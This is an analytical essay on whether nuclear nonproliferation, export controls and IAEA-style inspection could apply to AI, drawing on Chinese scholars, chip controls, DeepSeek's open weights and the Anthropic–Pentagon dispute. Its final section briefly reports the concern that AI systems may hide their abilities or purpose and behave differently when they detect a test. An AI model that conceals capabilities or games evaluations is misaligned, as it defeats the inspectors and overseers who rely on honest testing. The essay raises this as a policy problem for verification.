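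This is too sweeping. Developers and governments already test models for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They can set rules for the dangers they have identified, though they may miss ones nobody has imagined. Nuclear regulators also learned about some risks from accidents.

Zhu and colleagues similarly describe AI as a cluster of enabling technologies that must be combined with networks, robots or missiles before it can transform warfare. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, showed their destructive power as soon as they were used. Because AI is a set of technologies built into other systems, it is hard to say what an agreement on military AI would cover.

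Their main example is the campaign against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person controlling each attack. Seven non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012, and it grew to 151 organisations in 63 countries. Some of its leaders had helped win the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, and they hoped to repeat that success. But a ban must define what it prohibits, which is easier for landmines because soldiers can recognise, stockpile and destroy them. Governments disagree about which weapons count as autonomous, so campaigners cannot tell a government exactly what it must stop developing.

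Zhu and colleagues fear that a hasty and comprehensive ban would also hold back civilian AI and the economic growth it brings. They expect governments to get around the moral pressure. A government could argue that better technology will make autonomous weapons more likely to comply with the laws of war, or it could deploy them in the deep sea, far from people.

The problem of definition looks less serious given that the NPT never defines a nuclear weapon. Safeguards can work without a definition because they apply to uranium and plutonium, which chemists can identify and weigh. The nearest equivalent for AI may be the computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. That threshold is clear, but it measures size, so a small model that steers an attack drone would fall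 far below it.

Governments can also ban a use of AI instead of the technology itself. Zhu and colleagues suggest negotiating about realistic situations, such as an AI-guided attack on troops near a dam that could burst and flood civilians downstream. They also survey arms-control proposals that would restrict only certain weapons. Their objection is therefore strong against a ban on all military AI, but much weaker against a rule for one weapon or one kind of attack.

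### Who builds military AI?

The common contrast between nuclear states and AI companies is only partly right, because the American government and private firms made nuclear weapons together, as Zhu and colleagues themselves note. The government organised and paid for the first atomic bombs, but the chemical company DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for them. However, DuPont worked to a government order in government-owned plants, whereas AI companies chose to develop their models, own them and sell them mainly to civilians.

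In a 2024 article in the Journal of Strategy and Decision-Making, Zhang Luyao of Fudan University and Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies examine what this change means for armed forces. They compare the new technology firms with traditional arms contractors, which competed to supply what the military wanted and usually had little say in what that was. AI firms have more bargaining power because the military lacks their skills. They also keep their civilian customers, so they can adapt a commercial product for military use and later use what they learned to improve the product.

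AI companies can also remain involved after delivery, whereas a traditional contractor would mostly have finished its work when it handed over the weapons. Zhang and Lu give the example of Palantir, an American data-analysis company that supplied Ukraine's armed forces with software for intelligence and for tracking events on the battlefield. Its chief executive openly took Ukraine's side and visited President Volodymyr Zelensky, and Palantir's share price reportedly rose by 10 per cent in a day.

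Zhang and Lu give two reasons why such companies do not always follow their government's strategy. The first is that firms have their own values and profits to consider. They cite a Georgetown University report suggesting that Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which had supported American policy in Ukraine, might not fully follow Washington in a conflict with China because of their business there. The second is that international rules are unclear. No rule authorised or restrained what firms such as Microsoft and SpaceX did in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Zhang and Lu think this independence could make relations between rival states less predictable.

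They then compare four countries. They report that new commercial firms developed more than half of the new military applications of AI in the United States. France has merged some companies and brought commercial researchers directly into defence projects. Russia has a weak commercial AI sector and relies on its defence ministry and established contractors, which may make its system rigid. Israel has a strong commercial sector, but its military makes little use of it, preferring Israeli arms contractors and foreign technology companies.

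The article is more convincing on how companies help armed forces than on whether they restrain them. Zhang and Lu partly blame Israel's unrestrained use of AI in Gaza, including a system that helped choose targets, on the absence of companies that might have made the government reflect on the ethics. But they also report that Google and Amazon had a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli military, and they give no evidence that Israeli firms would have been more cautious. Their four cases do not include China, although its government has long promoted "military-civil fusion", the sharing of technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. The findings may therefore not apply to China, one of the two countries that any AI agreement would most need.

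### Two companies that refused

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video, is the best-known case of a company refusing military work on AI. Zhu and colleagues recount that after Google's role became public in March 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project. In June the head of Google's cloud business announced that the company would not renew the contract. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that shared ideas about the proper use of AI can slow the development of weapons. They also predict that nationalism and money will split the researchers who hold those ideas.

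The prediction was correct. Microsoft and Amazon later took part in Maven, according to Zhang and Lu, and in 2022 Google joined Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft in a $9 billion Pentagon cloud-computing deal. In January 2024 OpenAI quietly removed a ban on military use from its terms. The Pentagon lost one supplier for a time when Google refused, but the refusal did not keep AI out of the American military.

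Yang (2026), in *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理* ("Jiang Tianjiao on Anthropic and the risks and governance of military AI"), reports that the American developer Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using its Claude model for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. Western media had reported that American forces used Claude in operations against Venezuela and Iran, so Anthropic was not refusing all military work. On 27 February 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude and allowed six months to phase it out. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI soon announced an agreement to provide its models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

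Jiang Tianjiao, who researches AI governance at Fudan University, supports Anthropic's limits partly on technical grounds. He argues that current language models are not predictable, robust or safe enough for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and that their mistakes in battle could kill people and escalate a conflict. He also warns that if a government forces firms to abandon their ethics or face sanctions, the line between commercial and military AI will blur and security reviews may become "purely cosmetic". He wants states to agree at the United Nations on red lines for military AI, and the major powers to keep discussing the risks.

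Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS argues that punishing a firm for keeping its safeguards encourages other firms to put contracts ahead of safeguards. He doubts that traditional arms control suits AI, because AI is not a single weapon that inspectors can count. He still favours binding rules in tiers, starting with human control over the most dangerous lethal uses.

Both men spoke to *China Daily*, a state-run newspaper with an interest in publicising a quarrel between Washington and an American company. Their arguments apply to any country, but Yang quotes neither of them on whether a Chinese company could refuse a request from the Chinese armed forces. The question matters for their proposals because, if firms in only one country can refuse, that country's government may see their restraint as a military disadvantage.

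The two cases show both the power of AI companies and its limits. Anthropic could refuse a government in a way that few arms contractors would risk, and losing official business did not ruin it. Claude reached the top of Apple's app store, and the company's revenue reportedly jumped. Yet the Pentagon quickly found another supplier. A company's restrictions cover only its own models and last only as long as its managers keep them, so applying the same restrictions everywhere would require governments to impose them.

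### Can a treaty between states bind companies?

Su and Jia describe nuclear governance as based on treaties between states, led by the United States and the Soviet Union. They think AI needs a more flexible system that involves many kinds of participants and covers technical standards and ethics as well as security. Other critics go further and say a treaty between states cannot control a technology whose development is led by companies.

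The nuclear industry is a strong counterexample to that claim. American law has allowed private companies to own reactors under a government licence since 1954, and companies in several countries sell reactors, fuel and equipment abroad. The NPT binds these companies only through states. Its safeguards cover peaceful nuclear activity anywhere in the territory of a state without nuclear weapons, whoever owns the plant. Exporting states must make sure that safeguards will apply to the nuclear material and specialised equipment they send to such countries, so they require their companies to obtain export licences.

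This arrangement has failed at times. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. He later ran a network that bought parts from private workshops and supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2004, after the network was exposed, the UN Security Council required every state to pass and enforce laws against the spread of nuclear weapons to private groups. Governments responded by tightening their control of private suppliers, not by concluding that a treaty could not control companies.

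Private ownership does create other difficulties for AI. Zhu and colleagues write that the US Defense Department depends on private firms for AI more than ever, and that the two sides have to compromise because neither can simply command the other. A government that relies on a few companies for military strength may hesitate to regulate them strictly, and may also need their engineers to explain what it is regulating. Nuclear regulators have also had to deal with influential companies, but the companies that ran reactors to sell electricity were rarely essential to developing a country's next weapon.

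The NPT also does not cover the kind of work at issue in the Maven and Anthropic disputes. Its safeguards have never applied to the firms that help the five recognised nuclear powers build bombs, so an AI treaty copied from it would not restrict American and Chinese military contractors. Restricting them would require arms control, with the two governments limiting their own forces. The governments' reluctance to do this would be a bigger obstacle than the companies' independence.

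### A small number of developers

Only a few companies develop frontier AI, which makes them easier to control than a large number of private developers would be. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the leading American models, and their main competitors are a small group of Chinese companies, including the makers of DeepSeek and Kimi. Governments already license the operators of more than 400 nuclear power reactors worldwide. Licensing a dozen AI developers, most of them in two countries, should be administratively easier.

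Few organisations have the computing power and expertise to train one of the most capable models. Su and Jia give this too little weight when they say that the technical barriers to AI are relatively low, although that is true for a business adapting an existing model. Altman's 2023 proposal relied on a similar bottleneck among chip makers.

Companies other than the few frontier developers also matter, however. Zhang and Lu report that in 2023 the US Army divided nearly $6 million for AI work among 39 small companies. Some of the best-known military suppliers, such as Palantir and the drone maker Anduril, do not train the leading general models. Licences for frontier developers would miss much of this work. They would be more useful against dangers that only the most capable models pose, for as long as nobody releases comparable models with open weights.

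## Does AI spread too easily for nonproliferation to work?

Nuclear weapons require scarce material and plants that are hard to hide, while AI requires algorithms, data and computing power. Su and Jia argue that AI's inputs are easier to obtain and spread more readily, so governments cannot fully control AI with traditional tools such as export controls. If they are right, nonproliferation will fail for AI no matter how dangerous the technology is.

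Computing power is the easiest of the three ingredients to control because it depends on advanced chips that only a few companies can make, whereas researchers publish many of their algorithms and much training data comes from the open internet. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who obtains them can skip the training. Nonproliferation survived after the basic physics of the bomb became public decades ago because a design is useless without fissile material, but a file of weights needs only computers to run it. A nonproliferation policy for AI would therefore have to both restrict chips and keep weights secret.

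### How long it takes to copy a model

DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model in December 2024, so anyone can download them. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) gives the model's size as 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. DeepSeek's notes on the files describe an eight-bit format, which uses one byte per parameter, so the main model takes up about 671 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second carries an eighth of a gigabyte each second, so copying the model takes 671 × 8 = 5,368 seconds, or just under an hour and a half.

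The actual download is slightly larger, because DeepSeek includes an extra module of 14 billion parameters that helps the model predict several words ahead. Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about AI, measured the files at 687.9 gigabytes. The extra size adds about two minutes to the download time.

Newer models are bigger, but not by enough to slow copying much. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, from April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek stores many of them in half a byte each, so the file must be between 0.8 and 1.6 terabytes. The same connection would transfer it in two to four hours.

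Training a model takes much longer than copying it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips from the American company Nvidia and used 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days with every chip running. The company put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. Someone who downloads the model file also benefits from that research while paying only for an internet connection.

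Running the copy still takes hardware. An H800 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least nine of them to hold V3, and many more to serve a large number of users. A criminal group could rent nine chips, but it would struggle to rent a large data centre unnoticed. Computing power therefore still limits how heavily people can use a model, even when it no longer limits who can have one. Stealing plutonium leaves the owner with less of it, but copying weights leaves the original intact, so inspectors can't detect the theft by checking whether anything is missing.

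### Nuclear power, solar power and AI

Su and Jia illustrate the difference with a comparison between nuclear and solar power by Denis Hayes, who organised the first Earth Day. In his 1977 book *Rays of Hope*, Hayes argued that nuclear power needs a strong central authority because letting it spread freely would do irreparable harm, while solar power is better suited to loose arrangements in which people organise themselves.

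Su and Jia think AI is closer to solar power than to nuclear technology. Nuclear technology came mainly from secret, tightly controlled laboratories, while AI has advanced through open-source software and open research. They add that AI has to spread widely before it can deliver most of its benefits, because nobody can predict which uses will prove valuable.

The comparison with solar power works well for AI's benefits. A solar panel is useful on a farm or a factory roof, and its owner needs no permission from a national laboratory. But Hayes wanted central control of nuclear power because its free spread would be disastrous, not because it spread slowly, and Su and Jia accept that AI carries a risk of catastrophe. By Hayes's test, an AI system that could help someone make a biological weapon belongs with nuclear power even if it is easy to copy, because easy copying makes control harder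 but no less desirable.

Almost anyone can install a solar panel, but most of the world's panels are made in China. Likewise, millions of people use AI, but very few companies make the advanced chips it runs on. The comparison with solar power therefore doesn't rule out controlling AI where those chips are made.

### DeepSeek and the rule of January 2025

Su and Jia's test case is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States issued in January 2025. The law firm Steptoe's guide, *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, explains that the rule would have required licences worldwide for certain advanced chips and imposed the first export controls on model weights. Su and Jia describe it as a complete embargo on China, Russia, North Korea and some other countries, covering high-end chips, weights and cloud computing. They see it as an attempt to apply Cold War methods to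 a technology that those methods do not suit. They expect such embargoes to backfire, because countries under pressure speed up their own production.

They cite DeepSeek as evidence. They say its success may not mean China has broken through the American blockade, but they think its open release shows that the blockade is ineffective.

DeepSeek's success cannot show that the AI Diffusion Rule failed, because the rule was never enforced. DeepSeek had published V3's weights by 25 December 2024, three weeks before the United States issued the rule. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The formal repeal came only in late 2026 (Gayed 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*).

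DeepSeek is better evidence about the earlier controls, which date from October 2022, but even there the evidence is mixed. Nvidia had designed the H800 as a weaker chip that it could legally sell to China, and Washington banned its sale there in October 2023. DeepSeek thus showed that a skilled team could build an excellent model with second-best American chips, but not that a team could do so without American chips.

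The rule would not have restricted a model like V3. Its weight controls applied only to certain advanced closed-weight models, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, so the American government had already accepted that it could not usefully control weights that anyone can download. The rule also set a threshold of 10^26 training calculations. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and the model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. A common estimate is six calculations per active parameter per token, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24, roughly one-thirtieth of the threshold.

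Su and Jia's point about openness is stronger than their example suggests. If American companies keep their weights secret and a Chinese company publishes a comparable model, the technology spreads anyway. Nuclear suppliers faced the same problem, since one willing seller could undo the restraint of all the others, and they dealt with it by agreeing on common export rules. DeepSeek's open release shows that the United States alone cannot prevent the spread of AI, but it does not show whether an agreement that included China could.

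### Can governments still control the leading models?

Developers train today's frontier models on far more chips than the 2,048 DeepSeek used for V3. DeepSeek's chips would have drawn about 1.4 megawatts at full power, not counting cooling, while the largest new data centres draw hundreds of megawatts or more. Few companies can supply enough advanced chips for a data centre that size, and few sites can supply enough electricity. A government might therefore be able to stop others from training a leading model, even though it can't recall an older one already on thousands of computers. This is the best reply to the argument that AI spreads too easily to control, because it accepts nearly everything Su and Jia say about copying.

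Su and Jia concede that computing power became a bottleneck after large language models arrived, though it had not been one before. They see this change as a sign that AI is unpredictable, since a different technical approach could remove the bottleneck just as suddenly. That is possible, but controls on computing power can be useful until then, and governments can revise export lists when the technology changes.

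Falling costs are a more immediate difficulty. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. As developers learn to get more from each chip, a cluster too small to train this year's best model may be able to train an equally good one next year. Chip controls can delay the spread of a given capability but probably can't prevent it.

Chinese scholars disagree about such controls. Sun Chenghao makes the clearest case for them in a March 2026 CISS study, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("The misuse of AI by non-state actors and its impact on international security"). He wants governments to put highly capable models and key equipment under multilateral export controls. He also wants cloud companies to check who is renting their computers to train large models, since a terrorist group that cannot buy the computers could rent them.

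Sun acknowledges that the most prominent export rules are mainly meant to win a technological competition. But he thinks they also make it harder for unidentified users to obtain capable models, and he cites the January 2025 rule that Su and Jia call a failure. Washington had abandoned that rule ten months before Sun's chapter appeared, so it is weak evidence for either side. Sun also gives the rule's threshold as 10^28 calculations instead of 10^26.

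In the same study, Zheng Lefeng argues that advanced models, computing power and data are already widespread in civilian life, so governments cannot achieve nonproliferation by limiting numbers or controlling materials. His argument is convincing for computing power in general but less so for the very large clusters that frontier training requires.

Lu Chuanying's work helps explain why chip controls divide the two countries, though he takes no position on them. In CISS's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("AI development, application and governance in China and the United States", June 2026), he describes an American path that concentrates computing power in a few companies and uses export controls to preserve a technical lead. China's path, in his account, uses shared computing networks and many practical applications to spread AI through industry and public services. He does not call either path better,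 but if his description is right, restricting AI's spread would suit the American strategy and obstruct the Chinese one, whatever its effect on safety.

### American chip controls in 2026

The United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and in 2026 it tried to close several ways around the ban, including purchases through Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply any company whose ultimate parent is based in China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that American officials disagreed about whether there had been a gap in the rules. If there was, Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without a licence for 18 months.

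Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. The Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore's government confirmed that it had investigated the company over servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere, and Malaysia opened its own inquiry.

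Under a new rule that took effect on 19 November, data centres need a licence if they use controlled chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many sales to American-owned firms there. The rule's stated aim, quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

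Renting makes chips harder to control than nuclear plants. A country that pays a foreign plant to enrich uranium still has to ship the uranium home, past customs officers and inspectors. A company that trains a model in a foreign data centre can download the model. The Megaspeed case suggests that some companies can get around the controls. It also suggests that the controls restrict something valuable, because companies would hardly rent abroad or risk smuggling if they could easily do without American chips.

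These measures are nonproliferation only in a limited sense. They are meant to slow one rival and its companies, and they require no concession from the United States comparable to what the nuclear-armed states promised under the NPT. Chinese scholars who reject them may be objecting more to that one-sidedness than to the idea of controlling dangerous technology.

### How far behind are the open models?

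The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best public models from American companies by some months. Tom's Hardware reported in *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* that DeepSeek estimated in April 2026 that V4 was three to six months behind. A company's estimate of its own position deserves some caution, but V3 trailed GPT-4o by a roughly similar time.

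V4 also bears on Su and Jia's prediction that an embargo speeds up domestic production. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei. If so, a company can come within months of the frontier without American chips. Quartz's *DeepSeek is back with a new open-source AI model* (2026) reports only that DeepSeek adapted the model to run on Ascend chips. That would still reduce China's dependence on American chips, but running a model is much less demanding than training one.

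Either way, a few months is a very short delay by nuclear standards. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, China took 19 years, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Nonproliferation delayed the spread of nuclear weapons by decades, but when a developer keeps a frontier model secret, someone else currently publishes a similar one in less than a year.

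A short delay can still be useful. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, a delay of a few months gives companies time to fix them before criminals have an equivalent model. Delay is less useful against biological weapons, because nobody can develop and distribute new vaccines for many possible diseases in half a year.

### Terrorists, criminals and open models

Many scholars who want AI to spread among countries do not want it to reach terrorists. The CISS study addresses this problem. It grew out of talks in Munich in February 2026 with Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation. Three of its six authors are based at CISS. Xiao Qian is its deputy director, Sun is an associate research fellow, and Zheng is a researcher taking a doctorate in international law at Wuhan University. Lu is now a professor at Tongji University and an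 outside expert for CISS. Li Qiang directs the military law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, and Qi Haotian is an associate professor at Peking University.

Lu traces the danger to the incentives of terrorist and criminal groups. They do not need to develop AI, because they can use an open model or buy access to a commercial one. They benefit from open technology while their victims suffer the damage. They can also combine tools from open models, commercial platforms, anonymous online communities and black markets, which makes it hard to establish who was responsible. States worry about retaliation and their reputation, but a group that nobody can identify has less to fear.

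Xiao thinks AI's main contribution is to condense expert knowledge, so that a beginner can do what once took years of training. She cites a December 2025 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that three models from 2024 all gave fairly accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from commercially available DNA. Xiao does not claim that a model can make a weapon, and she notes that evidence of actual misuse is still at an early stage. But one of the three models, Meta's Llama 3.1, has open weights, so Meta cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and a control on new models would come too late to stop its spread.

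Sun describes terrorists' use of language models as scattered and experimental, and says it has not fundamentally changed terrorism. In Sun's examples, supporters of the Islamic State's Khorasan branch used an AI-generated newsreader to publicise the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, and in 2023 the Islamic State's media arm issued guidance on using such tools safely. None of these uses requires a frontier model, so they support measures against propaganda more than export controls on the strongest systems.

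### Openness with exceptions

Xiao rejects a simple choice between open and closed models. Users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, and developers can't see what happens to the models afterward. But closed models concentrate power in a few large companies, and people can misuse them too. She thinks the danger is the rapid, uncontrolled spread of particular capabilities, rather than openness itself. She would let developers release models with general reasoning or programming skills, but restrict any that tests showed could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or with sophisticated deception. Developers could also release a model in stages, or delay publishing its weights until safety research had caught up.

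Xiao's proposal is nonproliferation in the ordinary sense, although she does not present it that way. She wants to keep a dangerous capability from reaching more people by withholding what they need to get it. Unlike the NPT, which classifies countries by whether they already had nuclear weapons, she classifies models by what they can do.

Her proposal is hard to apply to general skills. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and programming is one of the skills she would normally leave open. The proposal also depends on testers finding a dangerous capability before release, since nobody can recall weights once they are published.

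Sun and Lu also both favour rules for open models. Lu wants a binding international agreement, drawing on the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, with minimum standards for safety reviews of open-source models. Sun wants governments to make their own open-source companies and research institutes responsible for their models, even after release. But he also supports sharing open-source technology to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, as he writes in his June essay.

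Continuing responsibility would be hard to put into practice. DeepSeek publishes V4's weights under the MIT License, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and resell them for almost any purpose. Sun says that mainstream open models come with a list of forbidden uses, but the MIT License has no such list. Even a developer that did impose conditions could not see whether a distant user was obeying them.

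Li's chapter shows that China relies mainly on other methods. The country has no single AI law, so regulators use laws on cybersecurity, data, biosecurity and online services. Companies check users' identities, label AI-generated content, test their models and report incidents. Li also recommends limits on deploying the riskiest models. These measures can work well for a chatbot that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can block users. They are much less effective for a model that someone has downloaded and runs abroad.

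Li also defines non-state actors broadly enough to include companies and universities, then says such actors are almost incapable of using advanced AI responsibly. Read literally, that claim applies to DeepSeek as well as to terrorist groups. The other scholars mostly limit the argument to criminal and extremist groups, and only that version is compatible with an open AI industry.

Qi is the most sceptical about restricting the spread of AI capability. He argues that an AI tool for biological design becomes very dangerous only when combined with other weaknesses, such as poor supervision of laboratories, easy access to materials across borders and practical know-how circulating online. He therefore prefers stronger regulators, better coordination and technical safeguards to "broad restrictions". One advantage of his approach is that governments can still control laboratories and materials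 after a model's weights are public. It helps less against cyberattacks, which require no materials beyond a computer.

Zheng argues that the NPT, although it binds states, also came to restrict terrorists because governments controlled nuclear materials, took responsibility for the companies and individuals on their territory, and agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. He thinks this would be hard to repeat with AI because it is cheap to obtain and largely commercial. He still uses the word "nonproliferation" for AI, but redefines it as many countries working together to prevent the most dangerous uses. He also called for China and the United States to resume official talks on AI, which their leaders agreed to do in May 2026.

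Fear of terrorists has therefore revived the aim of nonproliferation among some of these scholars, but only for certain users and certain capabilities. Sun goes furthest, since he would also bring back export controls. Xiao would withhold particular models, while Zheng proposes something closer to a ban on particular uses. Qi does not want to restrict the general spread of AI. None of them proposes a permanent division between countries that may have advanced AI and countries that may not.

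The distinction between groups and states is hard to apply in an export rule. Sun called for cloud companies to identify their customers so that terrorists could not train models in secret. Eight months later, the US government required overseas data centres to identify the end users they serve in China and several other countries, but this rule was aimed at Chinese AI companies.

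## Could inspectors check AI as they check nuclear material?

Rivals who agree to limit a technology need a way to check each other's compliance. IAEA inspectors check nuclear material mainly by accounting for it. The same method would fail for model weights but work fairly well for AI chips. Chinese scholars who write about verification are mostly pessimistic, and they rarely discuss chips.

### Accounting for plutonium

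A state under full safeguards declares its nuclear material and reports what enters and leaves each plant. Inspectors then check the plant's books against what they find there. In slightly simplified form, the sum given in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* is:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure only 109 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for.

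A discrepancy in the plutonium records is more worrying at some plants than at others. If the plutonium is inside fuel assemblies that inspectors can count, any discrepancy points to a mistake or a theft. If workers handle it as powder or liquid, some stays behind in the equipment and every measurement has a margin of error, so the records almost never balance exactly.

The IAEA judges a gap against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. Its safeguards glossary puts this at 8 kg for plutonium, so the missing kilogram in the example is an eighth of a significant quantity. But at a plant that processed 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 0.1 per cent could hide all 8 kg.

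Inspectors therefore need more than accounting records. The glossary lists ways to cheat, such as falsifying records, replacing fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant while the inspectors are there. Laboratory tests on samples help expose substitutes, while seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The timing of inspections depends on how fast someone could turn the material into bomb components. This would take 7 to 10 days with plutonium metal and one to three months with used reactor fuel.

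These checks cover only what a state has declared. In the 1990s, after the discovery of secret nuclear work in Iraq, the agency began to ask whether declarations were complete as well as correct. A 1997 model agreement gave inspectors wider access for this purpose. The agency still offers only "credible assurances", because it can't be certain that nothing is hidden.

As recognised nuclear powers, the United States and China are exempt from full safeguards. Each gives the IAEA a list of civilian facilities, and the agency may choose some of them to inspect. Under a strict AI agreement, both countries would have to accept closer inspection than the IAEA carries out at their nuclear plants.

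### Accounting for models and chips

Suppose an AI company starts the year with three copies of a model, makes one more and deletes none. Inspectors expect four copies and find four, so nothing is unaccounted for. If an engineer has secretly sent a fifth copy abroad, the declared stock is still four, and the inspectors still find nothing unaccounted for.

Monitoring like that done with cameras and seals at nuclear sites might work better for AI than stocktaking. Inspectors could watch a data centre's connections for outgoing files big enough to be a model. But they would have to catch the theft as it happened, because a later count would not reveal it. A thief would need a week or more to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts, but could use a copied model as soon as it reached suitable computers.

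Chips are much easier to account for because they are separate objects with serial numbers. A chip inventory should balance exactly, as it does for fuel assemblies. If a country has 100,000 chips, imports 20,000 and exports or scraps 5,000, inspectors should find 115,000. If they find 112,000, then 3,000 are unaccounted for, which would be a serious gap given that DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048. But a "significant quantity" of chips would soon shrink, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer chips, while the physics of plutonium doesn't change.

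A bigger problem is that nobody has a complete inventory of existing chips to start from. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. Smaller companies and unknown owners hold the rest. Epoch could identify the buildings housing just 15 per cent of the total, although it looked only for large sites.

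New chips are easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines needed to print them. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. The plan would also require China's cooperation, because Chinese factories make chips for Huawei.

Even a perfect count of chips would not show what they were doing. The same 10,000 chips could forecast the weather, run a chatbot or train a model that helps hackers. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, since an operator could put undeclared uranium into a declared reactor to make plutonium. But inspectors can look for the material this produces, while a forbidden training run produces only a file and leaves the chips looking the same.

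### Do inspectors know what to look for?

Su and Jia raise a more basic objection, that inspectors won't know what to look for if AI leaves everyone in "common ignorance" instead of the "information asymmetry" that nuclear regulators face. They say this ignorance arises partly because nobody fully understands how neural networks learn and developers adjust their models largely by trial and error.

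Su and Jia also conclude that the nuclear powers could compete and still cooperate against proliferation because they knew what they all wanted to prevent. With AI, they write, rivalry extends across many fields, and countries have not agreed on a limit to the risks they will accept.

Part of this argument confuses not knowing how a model works with not knowing what it can do. Testers can have a model attack a simulated company network and record whether it breaks in, how long it takes and how much it costs. They don't need to understand the model's parameters to do this. In CISS's June 2026 study, Xiao Qian names cyberattack, along with biological risk, as something neither China nor the United States wants. But a government may not know which foreign models can carry out cyberattacks and who is using them. This is information asymmetry, which Su and Jia associate with nuclear technology.

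Such tests can more easily show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, because a model that fails at a dangerous task today may succeed next month with better tools or instructions.

Nuclear regulators have also faced some uncertainty about dangers. By 1999 the IAEA's board was considering whether states might use neptunium and americium, two elements outside its normal safeguards, to make bombs. It thought neptunium posed much less risk than uranium or plutonium, and that americium posed practically no risk at the time. It still arranged to collect information about both. AI regulators could keep a similar watch for new dangers.

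### Chinese arguments about inspection

Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) discuss verification in the most detail, in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of America's military AI on US-China strategic stability"). Ding works at Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, and Jiang is the Fudan scholar who supported Anthropic's limits on military use.

They borrow a premise from a textbook by Li Bin, a Tsinghua professor and one of China's best-known arms-control specialists. Li is a physicist who once headed the arms control division of a Chinese institute for applied physics, according to the Carnegie Endowment's profile, *Li Bin*. His premise is that states arm themselves in response to the threat they perceive, which may be greater than the real one. If so, secrecy can cause an arms race even when neither side is planning an attack.

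Ding and Jiang think AI will increase this secrecy, and give four reasons why inspectors would struggle:

- Military AI consists largely of software, which a state can hide among ordinary computers.
- Companies update their products so quickly that an inspector's findings soon go out of date.
- An inspector who gains access to a system may still not understand its training data and parameters.
- Some systems may hide their abilities or purpose.

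The first two are good reasons to doubt that inspectors could check every military use of AI. A program that picks targets might fit on one ordinary server, and its owner could replace it overnight. The third is weaker, because inspectors can test a system without understanding all of it.

Ding and Jiang base the fourth on "robustness", which means that a system works reliably in difficult or hostile conditions. Robustness doesn't make a system deceptive, but the worry about deception is reasonable because a model could behave differently when it detects a test.

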